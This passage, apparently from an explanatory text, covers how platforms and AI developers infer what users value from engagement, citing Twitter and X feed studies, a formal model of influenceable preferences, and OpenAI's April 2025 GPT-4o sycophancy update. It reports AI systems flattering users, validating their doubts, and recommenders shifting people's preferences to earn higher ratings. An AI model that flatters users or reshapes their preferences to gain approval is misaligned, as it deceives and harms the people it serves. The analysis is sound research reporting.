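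They tested the method on notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users. They used the "See less often" button as the anchor, assuming that users never click it on notifications they value. They also assumed that users value half of all notifications, an assumption that mainly affects the scale of the results.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, users click the button on 1 percent of all notifications. They value half of the notifications and never click it on those, so they must click it on 2 percent of the rest. Among notifications they replied to, they click it on only 0.2 percent. Dividing 0.2 by 2 implies that they didn't value 10 percent of those notifications and valued the other 90 percent.

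This calculation requires that, among notifications users don't value, replying doesn't change the chance of clicking the button. The same assumption is false for opening a notification, because people often look at the tweet before deciding that they want to see less of this kind. If they click the button on 1.4 percent of the notifications they open, the formula implies that they value only 30 percent of those, and opening one would seem to be a bad sign. Milli and colleagues ran into this problem. In their data, users could open a notification from the phone's home screen or click on it inside the app. The table gives the estimated probability that a user values a notification after each behavior:

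| Behavior | Ignoring that people look first | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on it in the app | 32% | 65% |
| Opens it from the home screen | 44% | 69% |
| Watches the video | 25% | 77% |
| Replies | 57% | 93% |
| Lingers for more than 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

The second column is more plausible, but it depends on another assumption. The anchor no longer determines what a click means, so the researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. Suppose people click on 7 percent of random notifications and 10 percent of chosen ones. Unvalued notifications then account for 3.5 of the 10 percentage points (half of 7), so users value 65 percent of what they click on. If they actually valued a fifth of the random notifications, that share would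 be 75 percent. Milli and colleagues call this step heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them for reasons other than value.

A wrong anchor distorts everything the company infers from it. In the invented example, suppose one in ten clicks on "See less often" comes from someone who valued the notification but was busy. The estimate for replies would rise from 90 to 100 percent. If the share of such clicks were larger, the estimate would exceed 100 percent, and the company would at least know that something was wrong.

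Other errors leave no such trace. People sometimes use Twitter's "Favorite" button to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation, which makes it a weaker anchor. Someone who regrets an hour of videos may never click "See less often", and the method would then count impulsive viewing as valued. Milli and colleagues checked whether the results made sense, for example whether a reply counted for more than a click, but did not compare them with an independent measure of value.

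### What people said about their feeds

Asking people is a more direct check. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones as follows, in standard deviations:

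| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

The algorithm's tweets also expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility toward the reader's political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so the algorithm increased use while selecting political tweets that people said they wanted less. Across all tweets, though, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so engagement carries some information about what they want. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating tweets in a survey differs from scrolling past them.

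*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some kinds of engagement are much better evidence of users' values than others. The researchers asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts in each person's feed. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own.

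Reposts matched people's values fairly well (correlations of 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans), but replies hardly did (−0.07 and 0.06), perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted favorite.

This is hard to reconcile with the anchor method's estimate that users value 93 percent of the notifications they reply to. People may value the chance to argue with a post that offends them, and the two studies also covered different years and parts of the platform. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the 961 engagements that Epstein and colleagues recorded, so the newer evidence on them is thin. Still, a company that learned what replies mean on one part of its platform shouldn't assume they mean the same thing everywhere.

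### When exposure changes a taste

So far in this section, people's values have stayed fixed. Now suppose the health chatbot shows mostly reassuring answers to a random half of its users for a month, and mostly frank answers to the other half. Afterwards, everyone chooses between one answer of each kind:

| Shown for the past month | Choose the reassuring answer | Reward difference under Bradley-Terry |
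|---|---|---|
| Frank answers | 40% | −0.41 |
| Reassuring answers | 60% | +0.41 |

If frank answers leave tastes unchanged, the experiment correctly shows that a month of reassuring answers raises the share of users who choose them by 20 percentage points. The company now wants to decide whether to show reassuring or frank answers for the next 100 answers. Reassuring answers would make each user about 41 units worse off by their original preference, but about 41 units better off by the preference they would have after the month. More data would make both estimates more precise but would not establish which one should count.

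It matters why the preference changed. Users may have learned that reassuring answers are usually right, in which case the later preference is better informed. Or they may have got used to hearing what they want to hear. The choices would be the same in both cases.

Several assumptions from earlier sections fail here, including that each person has a fixed preference to learn. If the company pools equal numbers of choices from before and after the change, it gets 50 percent and concludes that users are indifferent, though they never were.

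Another assumption is that effects do not carry over from one period to the next. Suppose the company tests the effect of exposure by taking people who are used to reassuring answers and switching half of them to frank ones. If the taste they acquired for reassurance persists, 60 percent of each group will choose the reassuring answer, and the exposure will seem to have had no effect.

Exclusion can also fail. In the earlier example, a random instruction to be concise lowered approval from 62 to 58 percent, which implied that length adds 10 points among compliers. If the company gives the instruction to the same users for weeks, they may get used to short answers and approve of everything slightly more. The instruction then affects approval through taste as well as length. If that raises approval with the instruction to 60 percent, the estimate falls to (62 − 60)/0.4 = 5 points.

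Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found carry-over of this kind in an experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative in their opinions on policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it.

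This seems to be partly because people started following accounts that the algorithm showed them. Those who had switched to it were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account, and the share of posts from such accounts in their chronological feed would have been 9 percentage points higher. Turning the algorithm off doesn't remove those accounts. This also complicates the 2023 Twitter survey, because its chronological baseline came from accounts that the algorithm may have led people to follow.

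The experiment measured political opinions, not tastes in content, and found no effect on party identification. People who had chosen the chronological feed may respond differently from those who hadn't, which would explain some of the asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for recorded characteristics such as age and education, but not for traits such as a desire for control.

The learner can also carry effects over, even if users don't change, as in the celebrity content experiment. According to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, the platform intended that temporary campaign to serve the public good, but the campaign made the platform more engaging.

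### Which preference should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this choice formally. In its model, a person has a cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The person judges the AI system's actions by a reward function R_θ, and those actions can change θ.

Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate each one −100. If the system shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates the following ones +100. Suppose the system can show him ten in a row, and that showing him nothing scores zero:

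| Preference used to judge | Total for ten conspiracy theories |
|---|---|
| Bob's preference at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob's preference at each moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = +800 |
| Bob's preference at the end | +1,000 |

A recommender that maximizes clicks over time roughly follows the second row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. It would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist without anyone intending it.

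Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which preferences to satisfy, and find a case where each one goes wrong:

| Rule | Preference that counts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The one they end up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The one they start with | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
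| Natural shifts | Those they would have had without the AI system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The one at each moment, if the AI system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | May rule out almost any action |
| Myopic reward | The current one, looking one step ahead | Ignores later harm and makes the system less capable |
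| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Someone has to pick it |
| Unambiguous desirability | All of them: each must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Counting only the initial preference still leaves a reason to influence people. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. A system that follows his initial preference pushes him to become a poet and remain one.

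Planning further ahead doesn't reliably help either. A system that looks one step ahead will pick clickbait, because users only lose trust in it later. A longer horizon takes that loss of trust into account, but it also gives the system time to benefit from changing people. In Bob's case, showing conspiracy theories starts to benefit the system at the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a class of simple models, that a real-time system with a long enough horizon will always influence people if they give higher ratings on average after being influenced.

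The examples are toy problems, so they prove that each rule can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that the designer knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change, which strengthens the conclusion because the disagreement remains even with perfect knowledge. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can change our judgment while the mathematics stays the same, so the mathematics alone can't determine which preference should count. For example, if Bob dreaded exercise and came to love it, most people would welcome the influence.

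### The GPT-4o update

Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to the final-reward rule, because raters judge an answer after it may have persuaded or flattered them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results on standard question sets looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released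 the update because of the positive results from users.

The A/B test may have been valid, but it measured whether people liked the new model in the short run, while OpenAI needed to know whether the model was good for them. Random assignment can't correct that mismatch. Differences between users who gave feedback and those who didn't could also have biased the clicks, but the model might have become sycophantic even if every user had responded.

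It's less clear how much the clicks contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The case also doesn't show that the model changed anyone's preferences, since it was fully available for only a few days.

Experiments support the idea that people reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, sycophantic answers made people less inclined to act prosocially. Yet participants rated these answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. Return visits are therefore a problematic measure of value, because people may return to something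 without noticing that it harms them.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if users eventually tire of flattery. But if they come to like it, long-term satisfaction would reward the model for changing them, as in Bob's case. OpenAI's other plans, such as testing directly for sycophancy and letting expert judgment block a release, don't depend on what users like.

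### The case for trusting choices

Economists have good reasons to prefer choices to surveys. Survey respondents don't have to act on their answers, and they may say what they think the researcher wants to hear or what makes them look good. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may also have tired of rating about twenty tweets each.

Answers also depend on how the question is asked. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people like a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. People's preferences can also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or price them. A company that replaces clicks with surveys therefore gets a measure with its own framing effects.

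Following stated preferences doesn't always lead to a better feed either. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets they had for each person by what that person said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. With only about twenty tweets per person, the re-ranking couldn't test whether people would have welcomed more civil posts from their opponents.

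There is also a moral objection to overriding choices. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Refusing would respect her earlier wish but treat an adult as unable to decide what to eat. Choosing between the impulsive and reflective selves raises the same difficulty. Kleinberg and colleagues side with the reflective self by assumption, but someone who puts off a diet to enjoy a party isn't necessarily making a mistake. A company that decides which of its users' choices are mistakes can easily be wrong, and it may have a financial interest in the answer.

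Letting people make some choices in advance avoids part of this conflict. Participants in the phone experiment did this when they set their own time limits. A chatbot could likewise let users ask for frank answers before they have a question they are anxious about. The company would still rely on choices, but ones that people make with more distance. Few people change their settings, though, so many would get the default. The company would still need a rule for Alice, who makes one request in advance and the opposite one later.

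Surveys and choices can also be used together. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. Better retention gives companies a commercial reason to ask people what they want, but it is weaker evidence that users are better off, because retention is itself a kind of engagement.
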